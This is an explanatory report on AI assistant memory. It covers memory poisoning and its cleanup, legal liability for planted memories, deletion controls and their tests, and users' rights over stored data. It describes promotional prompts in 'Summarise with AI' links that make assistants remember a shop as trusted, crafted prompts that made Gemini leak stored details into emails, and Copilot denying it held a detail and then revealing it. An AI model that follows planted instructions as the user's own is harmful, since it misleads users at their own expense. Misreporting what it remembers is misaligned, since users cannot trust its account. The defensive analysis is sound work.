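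In *MemSecBench*, Chen and colleagues poisoned the memories of 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, then gave each agent a general request to clean up. On average, the agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. One memory system, A-MEM, produced the best result (93.3% with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5) and the worst (21.2% with Hermes and DeepSeek V4-Pro), so the choice of memory system alone doesn't determine how well the cleanup works.

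*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) searches for entries derived from a faulty memory by looking for specific details, such as numbers and dates, that appear in that memory and in no clean one. It quarantines the notes that contain them and can rerun the affected steps. This suits details that are easy to match, such as an account number, but a vague note that the supplier "prefers the new arrangements" could be missed and stay active. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who reports a repair list which derived entries they fixed and tested, and which they couldn't reach.

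A falsehood inside an otherwise true entry is even harder to remove. *memorywire* (2026) reports that every automatic method short of wiping the memory store failed on such entries, because deleting the entry would also delete the true part. Its recovery tool sets these entries aside for a person to review, which is slow but probably right for payment details.

Rolling back an agent's memory store doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made. If the agent repeats its earlier steps from the restored copy, it can send the payment again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns about this and argues that the system must keep a record of actions it can't undo. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offered any way to roll back.

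### Standards and products

Two security catalogues now cover memory poisoning. One is the December 2025 top ten for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, which includes it as ASI06, according to Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*. OWASP recommends recording where stored information came from. In *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, Schneider proposes several layers of defence, including scoring incoming text for trust, taking trust into account during retrieval, and monitoring the agent's behaviour.

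MITRE ATLAS lists the attack as AML.T0080, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, and defines it as manipulating the context a model uses, either through stored memory or through earlier messages in a thread. A separate entry, AML.M0031, covers defences. According to a summary in PromptRiskDB, a third-party database, developers should authenticate and validate memory updates from outside the agent, check retrieved memories before the agent acts, monitor the store and have a way to repair it. The advice is sensible, but a company could meet every recommendation with a filter that misses plain false statements.

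Some products use these ideas. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, and Copilot requests approval before it saves something important on a work account. Radware found a way around OpenAI's limit on memory use, which suggests that restricting one sequence of events is a weaker defence than restricting what untrusted text may do.

Pre-filled links need separate treatment because their text counts as the user's own message. Motwani's and Louck's systems would both give that text the user's full authority unless the developer marked it as outside text. A product could put the text in the message box without sending it, or save no memories from it. Neither rule would inconvenience users much, since few people need a website's button to write their preferences for them. Microsoft found that some promotional prompts that had reportedly worked on Copilot no longer did, which suggests that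 product changes can help.

Some protections, such as the filter that Unit 42 left off in its test of the travel assistant, work only if a developer switches them on. A traveller using such an assistant would have no obvious way to tell whether the filter was on.

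## Who is legally responsible for a planted memory

Suppose a user reads an article about running shoes on a shop's website and clicks "Summarise with AI". This opens an assistant with a pre-filled message that includes an instruction to remember the shop as a trusted source. Six weeks later the user asks the assistant where to buy running shoes. It recommends the shop, and the user pays €140 for a pair that costs €110 elsewhere.

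The user could blame the shop, the assistant's provider or, on a work account, the employer. Any of them might reply that the user clicked the button. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, so lawyers would have to apply laws written for other problems.

### The shop

Three laws are the most obvious candidates. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading consumers. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which the FTC enforces, bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. The elements below are settled law, but how they apply to the button is open to argument.

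| Law | What the case requires | The shop's button |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, misleading omission | A business promoting or selling to consumers | Met |
| | Hidden commercial intent or other important information | Probably met: the label mentions only a summary |
| | A likely effect on an average consumer's decisions about buying | Arguable |
| FTC Act, deception | Conduct likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Probably met |
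| | A point that matters to the consumer's choices | Probably met |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury | Doubtful for one €30 loss, stronger across many users |
| | Injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid | Arguable, since a careful user could read the link |
| | No outweighing benefit | Probably met: a summary doesn't need the lasting note |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damage | A command sent knowingly | Probably met |
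| | Intentional damage to data or a system, without authorisation | Doubtful |

Under the EU directive, the shop's best defence is that its message influenced software, not a person. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. This defence is weaker for the button than for hidden text that only an assistant reads, because the button's label also misled the person who clicked it.

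A consumer authority wouldn't need to prove that the button caused a particular sale, because the directive covers practices that are likely to affect a decision. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that even entering a shop can count as such a decision. A user who wants compensation has a harder task, because they would have to connect the purchase to a memory they may never have seen. The simplest remedy may be to cancel the purchase, since EU consumers can usually cancel online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

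The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would apply to the button more directly. It would replace the directive but keep the substance of its rules. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban any trader from designing an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The existing ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, not an ordinary shop's website. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only for widespread infringements across the EU, so a small local shop would normally face its national authority.

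The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act for people (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

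Microsoft's researchers compare promotional memories to adware, software that people install without realising it and that keeps showing them advertisements. In 2006 the adware company Zango agreed to pay $3 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had installed such software without proper notice and made it hard to remove. A hidden note in an assistant's memory resembles adware, although a settlement doesn't bind courts in later cases. Users can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act themselves, so they would have to rely on state consumer laws, many of which allow private claims.

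Hacking laws don't apply well here because the user opened the link from their own account. The shop can argue that the user authorised the message, and the user can reply that they agreed only to a summary. The US offence also requires intentional damage, which includes impairing the integrity of data, and it's far from clear that a flattering note does that. Britain's Computer Misuse Act may apply a little better because it covers reckless acts that could make data unreliable, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the shop knew it lacked authorisation. The case would be much stronger against someone who forged a request from the user's browser, as in LayerX's demonstration, or planted an instruction to steal data.

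No regulator is known to have acted on a promotional memory or issued guidance on one. Microsoft's published examples use placeholders instead of the names of the companies it caught, so a regulator would have to ask Microsoft for the names or find the buttons itself.

### The provider

The provider's clearest existing duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A false note that a user trusts a certain shop is still personal data, because it is about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(f) requires the controller, meaning whoever decides how and why to use personal data, to keep it appropriately secure, including against unauthorised processing. Article 32 extends the security duty to companies that process data on a controller's behalf. Security measures must suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Where appropriate, they include protecting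 the integrity of the systems and regularly testing the safeguards.

The provider doesn't have to stop every attack. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. Breaches of Article 32 can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum doubles for breaches of the principles in Article 5.

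It is debatable whether the shop's note counts as a security failure. The provider could say that it processed a logged-in user's message exactly as instructed. But Tenable and Microsoft have both publicized the risk of pre-filled links, and it would be inexpensive to hold the text back until the user has read it or to keep it out of memory. A provider that did neither would therefore find it harder to defend its security as appropriate.

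The EU's AI Act has a more specific duty, but it usually won't apply. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and deceptive inputs but not memory poisoning, though the general wording seems broad enough to cover that too.

A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that recommends running shoes is not high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duty for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose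 models cover the model, but the planted note is stored outside it.

Product liability law may help with more serious harm. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, lists the new EU Product Liability Directive as one way to hold businesses liable for wrong information from a chatbot. The directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not for a bad bargain, so it wouldn't cover the €30. A user who had an allergic reaction because of a planted note about peanuts might have a claim if the assistant was defective. The outsider's role in the harm wouldn't reduce the provider's liability.

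US law has no general equivalent of Article 32. The FTC can treat poor data security as an unfair practice, as a federal appeals court confirmed in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham. But the FTC would need to prove the same elements of unfairness as in a case against the shop.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

If the assistant is ChatGPT, its provider, OpenAI, has further duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated 31 August 2026, classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights, elections and minors, by January 2027. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists independent audits, transparency reports and data access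 for approved researchers among the other requirements. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

These duties could help against planted memories. OpenAI must consider risks to consumer protection, including how deliberate manipulation of its service affects them. Approved researchers could also request data, subject to privacy safeguards, on how many memory stores contain known promotional prompts, which Microsoft's count of links could not show. But a duty to manage systemic risks doesn't require OpenAI to prevent every false entry, and one shop's button is hardly a systemic risk by itself.

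It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but PYMNTS notes that OpenAI's published figures count only the use of search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that ordinary conversations are largely outside the designation. If so, asking ChatGPT to look up current shoe prices would be covered, but a chat about which shop to trust might not be. Before the designation, Tech Policy Press quoted a similar objection from the legal scholar Joan Barata that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search.

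*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the scope could be wider. The designation decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 also requires OpenAI to assess its service's "related systems", which the paper argues may include the chat function. The European Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and has said that its investigative powers extend to related systems where applicable.

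Neither side of this dispute deals with memory directly. The best argument for including it is probably that memory can, in practice, affect the function that the Commission designated. This happens if ChatGPT uses a stored note about a trusted shop to choose or rank search results. If the note only influences a conversation without a search, the argument depends on whether chat counts as a related system.

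Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that advertising rules will require OpenAI to publish a repository of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT. The shop's note promotes the shop but earns OpenAI nothing, so it probably wouldn't count as an advertisement or appear in the repository.

The category also affects liability. Stan explains that classifying ChatGPT as a platform could have brought it under rules that protect companies hosting other people's content. A provider might still argue that it only stored the note at the user's request, but that argument is weaker for the later recommendation, which the assistant wrote itself.

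### The employer and the user

If the user clicked the button at work, the employer will often be the controller of the data in the assistant's memory, with the provider processing it on the employer's behalf. Both would then have security duties under Article 32. The employer can decide whether staff need memory, check what the administrator settings allow and tell staff how to review their saved entries, but it can't inspect the provider's software that writes the memories.

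An employer can also look for suspicious links. Microsoft's queries search email, Teams messages and recorded clicks for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". They go back at most 30 days, so an employer that started looking only after the purchase would miss a click from six weeks earlier. Web traffic logs or browser histories might still show it.

If the employee bought the shoes for the company, the company couldn't rely on the EU's unfair practices rules, which protect only consumers. It would have to use contract law or the separate rules on misleading advertising to businesses. According to Inside Privacy, traders are fully responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers, so a retailer that provides an assistant to its own customers couldn't simply blame whoever planted the information.

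The user could have hovered over the button and read the address, which contains the prompt. Microsoft recommends this, along with checking saved memories and asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. But a phone has no pointer, and the prompt may be a long string of encoded text. Few people would expect a button that offers a summary to change their assistant's later advice. Some national laws might let a court reduce a user's compensation for carelessness, but clicking an ordinary button on a real shop's website is weak evidence of carelessness.

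Domínguez de Olazábal objects more generally to laws that leave people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. The article criticizes the off switch that the Digital Fairness Act would require for addictive features, and warns that such controls could end up like cookie banners. A memory settings page has the same weakness if it is the main protection, because users won't look for the page unless they already know about the problem.

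### Should the duty fall on the provider?

The best argument for making the provider responsible is that it controls both the memory writer and the memory store. It can change how pre-filled links work for every user at once. It also chooses the software around the model, which strongly affects how often false memories get saved. After an attack, only the provider can search every account for a planted sentence.

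The objection is that a provider can't judge every claim by every third party. A filter can't tell from a sentence on the shop's website whether the shop is reliable. If a provider had to pay for each false memory, it might stop saving useful information or favour large, familiar businesses over small ones. It would also be paying for a deception that the shop profited from.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. The provider can tell that a message came from a pre-filled link without knowing whether the shop is trustworthy. The law could require the provider to record that source and keep such text out of memory unless the user clearly agreed, while the shop stayed liable for the deception. This wouldn't help a user who pasted the same text by hand, because the software may have no way to tell who wrote it. No current law explicitly imposes such a duty, though a data protection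 authority could arguably derive much of it from Article 32.

Who is responsible will become a more pressing question as agents start to make purchases. CERRE cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online shopping transactions by 2030. EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, but it hasn't settled whether an agent can do this for them. Busch argues for rules that distinguish an agent that asks for confirmation at every step from one that buys independently. If the assistant had ordered the running shoes itself, existing law would give little guidance on how to divide the €30 loss between the user, the provider and the shop.

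## Seeing, correcting and deleting memories

A user whose assistant keeps suggesting peanuts has to find the false entry saying they outgrew their allergy before they can remove it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all let people view, change and delete memories, but they differ in how much they show and how much a deletion removes.

### The controls in each product

| Assistant | How to see memories | How to tell what shaped an answer | What switching memory off does | Temporary chat |
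|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A list of saved memories, or a summary that may omit details | Sources under the answer, which may be incomplete | Stops personalisation; past chats stay | Yes, with or without existing memories |
| Claude | A list of topics | Links to the past chats Claude used | Pausing keeps the entries; resetting deletes them | Yes, called incognito |
| Gemini | A list of saved info and, for some users, a summary | A label for saved info, occasionally wrong | Stops personalisation; some users can do this for a single chat | Yes |
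| Copilot, personal account | Ask "What do you know about me?" | Microsoft's privacy pages describe no way | Copilot forgets its memories; past chats stay | Microsoft describes one for work and school accounts |

According to Anthropic, Claude's list contains everything Claude remembers, and users can edit any topic on it. ChatGPT's summary page has a "Don't mention this again" option that is easy to mistake for deletion. OpenAI says the option makes ChatGPT bring up the subject less often but leaves the original chat, file or email in place.

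Users of Gemini's Personal Intelligence who think a memory has skewed an answer can select "Try without personalization", and Google says Gemini will then answer again without it. If the new answer no longer recommends a certain accounting service, for example, a memory may have caused the recommendation, though answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

Microsoft says that Copilot forgets its memories when the user of a personal account turns off personalisation. On a work or school account, turning off saved memories only stops Copilot from applying them, and Microsoft keeps the entries until the user deletes them, individually or all at once.

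A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory, but the provider still holds a copy for a while. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, incognito chats stay available to the organisation's owners for at least 30 days, and Microsoft warns that an employer's administrator may be able to read temporary chats in Copilot. Users also have to choose this mode at the start, so it doesn't help someone who realises halfway through that they have said too much.

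### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the user with the peanut allergy finds the false entry in ChatGPT's saved memories and wants to remove every trace of it.

Users who want to remove a memory from ChatGPT start by deleting the entry itself. ChatGPT then stops using it, but OpenAI may keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Unless the user also deletes the chat in which ChatGPT read the recipe page, ChatGPT can draw on it later and pick up the false claim again. The chat record may also contain the exact wording of the saved memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered 2,050 saved memories from conversation records that 80 users had obtained from OpenAI and donated. They could do this because the records included the messages in which ChatGPT saved each memory.

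Assistants differ in what happens to memories when a user deletes a chat. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a chat also removed its contents from the summary. In the current version, memories from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them too. With Gemini's past-chats feature, users stop Gemini from using a chat by deleting it.

The automatic summary comes next and may repeat the claim in different words. The user can correct the claim there, but the change can take time to spread. If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules everything ChatGPT has derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

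The recipe may also be in a saved file or a connected email account. Disconnecting the account stops ChatGPT from reading it again, but doesn't delete earlier chats that used its contents. A memory system that searches by meaning also stores an embedding of each entry, and a badly designed deletion can leave it behind. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-based memory assistant, describes putting everything in one database to avoid this.

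Google's general retention policy allows about two months to delete data from its active systems and up to six months for encrypted backups. OpenAI's help page on memory gives no separate period for backups.

Copies used as training data are the hardest to remove. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Turning it off keeps future chats out of training, but deleting a chat doesn't undo training that has already happened. Google has people review some Gemini chats, and it keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account first, but their contents can still identify someone.

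Other people may also have copies of a deleted chat. According to Google, the public link to a shared Gemini chat still works after the user deletes the chat, until the user deletes the link too. If an employer uses Vault, Google's archiving service, a deleted chat disappears from the employee's view but stays in the archive for as long as the employer's rules require, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*.

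### Testing whether deletion works

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the deletion controls from the outside in June and July 2026. They invented two people using 83 kinds of personal detail, from favourite foods to medical conditions, and chose unusual values an assistant was unlikely to guess. They used these personas to chat with five assistants, including the companion app Replika.

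The researchers then deleted the chats and checked what remained in memory. They looked at the memory settings, asked general questions about what the assistants remembered, and asked about each detail separately. In another round, they also deleted the saved memories, waited 48 hours and questioned the assistants again.

The first three figures in the table are the share of the 83 details that turned up at least once after chats with no request to remember anything. The last figure is the average share of answers that revealed the detail in question after full deletion, and it includes tests where the chats contained phrases such as "remember this".

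| Assistant | In memory settings | General question | Specific questions | After full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 10.4% |

ChatGPT gave many more details when asked about them one by one than its settings showed. Claude's list matched the details it gave, which supports Anthropic's description of the list. Asking an assistant what it remembers worked poorly on all four. Microsoft suggests asking this to check that Copilot has forgotten something, but in one test Copilot replied that it didn't have the user's date of birth, then gave it in response to a less direct prompt.

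The results after full deletion are worrying but harder to interpret. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days for some deletions, so a test after 48 hours can't distinguish a slow deletion from a failed one. Repeating the test after five weeks would help. Oddly, when asked directly after deletion, Copilot revealed 23.8% of details in the ordinary tests but only 1.9% in the tests with memory phrases, although it had saved more in the second set. The tests used only two invented users, so a failed or delayed deletion on one account could have produced much of that difference.

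Deleting a memory also can't take back information the assistant has already shared. In a separate test, Jarin and colleagues used prompts designed to make Gemini include stored details in emails to another person. It did so in 31.9% of attempts, and 71% of the details appeared in at least one email.

### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, such as ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

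The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and developers who used OpenAI's models without an agreement that nothing would be kept. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also applied to temporary chats, so records were kept even for people who had chosen that mode to avoid leaving one. A ChatGPT user tried to intervene in the case to protect their own chats, but the judge refused. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

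OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end it. Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October, and OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved and continue saving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The order covered logs of ChatGPT's output, not the list of saved memories. But if ChatGPT had repeated a memory in a reply, that copy would have been in the logs. For about four months, a user with no connection to the lawsuit could follow every deletion step above and still leave a copy behind.

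European law doesn't clearly settle such a conflict. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that EU or member-state law requires it to keep, but an American court order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could have relied on a separate exception for data needed for legal claims, though it is debatable whether millions of unrelated chats were all necessary.

### What users can demand by law

The GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act give users rights that don't depend on which buttons a company provides.

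| What the user wants | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| To see the data | Article 15: a copy, and any available information about the source if it wasn't the user | A right to know, including inferences used to build a profile |
| To correct it | Article 16: without undue delay | Commercially reasonable efforts to correct it |
| To erase it | Article 17: with exceptions, such as legal claims | A right to delete what the business collected from the consumer |
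| To stop its use | Article 21: a right to object if the company relies on its legitimate interests | No general right to object, but some rights to opt out of sale or sharing and to limit uses of sensitive data |

A company normally has one month to respond to a request under the GDPR and 45 days under California law, and both laws allow extensions. The right to take data to another service has its own rules.

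A profile that an assistant infers about a user almost certainly counts as personal data under the GDPR. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. Suppose an assistant infers from several chats that a user is afraid of failing at work, and saves a note of it. The user never said so, but the note is about them and will shape the answers they get. A company therefore can't meet an access request just by pointing to a summary that leaves such notes out.

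*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found personal data in 28% of ChatGPT memories and psychological information in 52%. The share that legally counts as personal data is probably close to 100%. GPT-4o, which labelled the memories, seems to have looked for obvious items such as names and health conditions, but even "prefers short answers" is personal data when it belongs to an identifiable user's account.

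A planted falsehood about the user is also personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct mistakes, which would make little sense if false data weren't personal data. The user only has to prove that they still have the allergy, not that anyone attacked them. A note that only describes a certain shop as reliable is a harder case, because it doesn't mention the user. It probably still qualifies as personal data under the *Nowak* test, since the assistant keeps it to personalise that user's answers.

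The right to learn the source could be particularly useful after an attack, because it might lead the user back to the recipe page. But it covers only available information, so if the memory system saved the note without recording where it came from, the company may have nothing to disclose.

An inference can be difficult to correct if it isn't clearly true or false. A user may disagree that they fear failure, and the company may reply that its note fairly reflects what they wrote. About 84% of the memories studied in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* were directly grounded in what the user had said, and users might have better reason to challenge the rest. Asking for deletion is likely to be simpler than arguing over the wording of a disputed judgement about someone's character.

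California law protects inferences less evenly. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know covers inferences a business generates. But the right to delete applies only to information collected from the consumer, so a company could argue that it may keep its own conclusions or a falsehood taken from a web page. The right to correct has no such limit. A law in force since 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

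### False statements by chatbots

Regulators have dealt with false statements by chatbots, but not yet with a false memory. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because the chatbot gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI restored the service in April after adding a way for people to request that false information be erased. The company said correcting the information wasn't technically possible at the time.

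The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about ChatGPT giving false information about people. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the answer but not correct it. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his children, and mixed in true details about his family and home town. No final decision on either complaint appears to be public.

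A task force of EU data protection authorities said in May 2024 that warning users about possible errors isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. OpenAI argued in these cases that a model's knowledge is spread through billions of numbers, with no single record to fix. That argument is far weaker for persistent memory, because the false entry about the allergy is text in a database and the products already have a button for editing it.

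The right to object depends on the company's legal basis for using the data, and Google's is hard to determine. Its privacy notice says it relies on consent for features including Memory in the EU and UK. But the same notice also cites legitimate interests for using past conversations to make answers more relevant. If Google relies on consent, the user can withdraw it. If it relies on legitimate interests, the user can object, but Google could in principle refuse by showing compelling grounds.

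The default setting would also make it hard for Google to rely on consent. Google launched the feature in the UK with Memory switched on, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. A switch that is on by default can't provide consent, though Google may obtain it on a separate screen.

### Do people know what is stored?

Most people don't choose what their assistant remembers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, only 84 of the 2,050 memories (4%) followed an explicit request, and 25 of the 80 participants had ever made one. The researchers identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT.

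This means that users can't know what is in the store just by recalling what they asked the assistant to keep, but it doesn't prove that they object to automatic saving.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 people in the US about 179 occasions when they had wanted an AI assistant to forget something. Participants often didn't know whether the assistant had saved the information. Some couldn't find the right entry or the delete button, and others didn't try because they didn't expect it to help. Even those who had deleted something wondered whether it was really gone. Their doubt looks reasonable given the tests by Jarin and colleagues.

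The information they regretted sharing went well beyond the usual legal categories and included low self-esteem, loneliness and conflicts with friends. Someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are secretly looking for another job. A filter that blocks only identity numbers and diagnoses would miss most of this.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), based on interviews with 18 users, similarly found that many only partly understood how memory works. They wanted finer control over what the assistant creates, uses and updates. Neither study can show how common these problems are, because Xu and colleagues recruited only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, and 18 interviews are too few to estimate a percentage. It is also unclear how many ordinary users ever open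 their memory settings.

### Consent before storage

In *Memory as cookies?*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) propose requiring companies to ask users before storing memories on their devices. They argue that EU law can already treat such memory like a cookie, the small file a website leaves in a browser. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads it from there. Its only relevant exception is for storage strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

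Zhang and Zhu say that local memory easily meets the conditions because it consists of information, it sits on the user's phone or computer, and the assistant both stores it and reads it back. Like many cookies, it also serves purposes such as recognising people and personalising a service.

On this reading, "remember that I'm allergic to peanuts" would probably need no separate consent, because the user has asked the assistant to store it. A note that the assistant saves unasked would be much harder to fit into the exception. If local assistants behave like ChatGPT, the great majority of entries would be unrequested notes.

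The proposal has a large gap, however, because ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot keep users' memories mainly on company servers, where the cookie rule doesn't apply in the same way. The rule would mostly affect agents such as OpenClaw, which writes its memory to the user's disk, and phones with a built-in assistant. Zhang and Zhu recognise that if local storage brings more legal work than cloud storage, companies have a reason to choose the cloud, even though keeping the data on the device may protect privacy better.

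They also worry about adding to rules that are already hard to follow, citing research that identified 22 separate legal requirements for a valid cookie banner. To address this, they suggest using the European Commission's proposed GDPR reform. The proposed Article 88a would allow storage without consent for an explicitly requested service, and a new recital could explain how that applies to an agent's memory.

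The practical objection is that people click through consent prompts without reading them. Research on cookie banners suggests that the design of the prompt strongly affects how people respond. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that only 11.8% of the banners it examined met minimal legal requirements. In its experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. If removing one button has that much effect, people's responses are a poor guide to what they want.

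Memory prompts could work even less well. Asking once, when the user installs the assistant, is too early because nobody knows yet what the user will tell it. If the assistant asks before each entry, people stop reading the prompts, as they do with all repeated approvals. Consent to storage also doesn't establish that the stored claim is true.

Still, the objection applies more to bad prompts than to asking. In *REMORA*'s survey, 92% of participants were concerned about a system keeping their conversation history, yet 64% would accept an assistant that listened with their consent. People who hold both views don't want memory banned, but turning it on by default without asking disregards their concern.

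Xu and colleagues instead had users set a rule once. Their prototype, Fence, protects 15 categories of sensitive information by default, and users untick any that the assistant may remember. A small model on the user's side checks each conversation. If it finds protected information, the assistant can still use it to answer, but the conversation stays out of memory and disappears after 24 hours unless the user decides otherwise.

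Fifteen people compared Fence with ordinary controls for deleting memories afterwards. They found Fence more usable and trustworthy, and said they understood better what the assistant would remember. They didn't mind the initial setup because it saved them from managing entries one by one. But each session lasted about an hour and used an invented scenario, so the trial couldn't show whether people would keep the rules up to date or notice when the model misclassified a conversation.

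Protective defaults can also make users repeat themselves. Health is one of Fence's 15 categories, so a user with a peanut allergy who left every box ticked would have to mention it again each time they asked for a recipe.

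## Laws on taking assistant memory elsewhere

A user who switches from ChatGPT to Claude after two years has to repeat details such as a peanut allergy, unless they can transfer their old memories. Data portability is the ability to obtain one's data in a reusable form and pass it to another service. European law gives people some portability rights, though legislators didn't write them with assistant memory in mind. Two American bills that covered assistant memory, in California and Virginia, failed in 2026.

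### Three sample entries

What a user can take depends largely on how the company got the information. Suppose an assistant's memory store contains these entries:

- "Allergic to peanuts", which the user typed in a chat.
- "Opened the app at 11.40 pm on Tuesday", which the service observed.
- "Afraid of failing at work", which the assistant inferred from several conversations.

The table shows which of them each law or bill would let the user take.

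| Law or bill | Who must comply | Typed | Observed | Inferred | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Companies relying on consent or a contract | Yes | Yes | No | In force |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) | Designated services of very large platforms | Yes | Yes | No, according to draft guidelines | In force, but covers no AI assistant yet |
| Data Act | Makers of connected devices, and cloud providers | Rarely | Rarely | No | In force |
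| California AB 2169 | AI model companies and social media companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Virginia SB 85 | AI system operators and social media platforms | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Failed |
| Utah and South Dakota acts | Social media platforms | No | No | No | Utah's in force, South Dakota's from July 2027 |

The categories are not always easy to separate. The time of one visit is an observation, but "often awake late" is already a conclusion. Even the allergy entry is the assistant's wording of what the user typed, so a company could try to claim it as its own work. That argument is weak when the note adds nothing to what the user said. Most of the saved ChatGPT memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* stayed close to the user's statements, so a law that excludes inferences should still cover most of a list of saved facts. It would probably cover less of an automatic summary.

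### The GDPR

Article 20 of the GDPR applies to companies of every size. A user can ask for the personal data they have provided, and the company must supply it in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, normally within a month. The user can then give the file to another service, or have the company send the data there directly where this is technically feasible. The GDPR doesn't oblige companies to make their systems compatible.

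That condition has mattered in Europe, according to *Our regular regulatory roundup* by the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that works on portability and whose partners include Apple, Google and Meta. The group expects similar wording in Chile's new data protection law to matter too.

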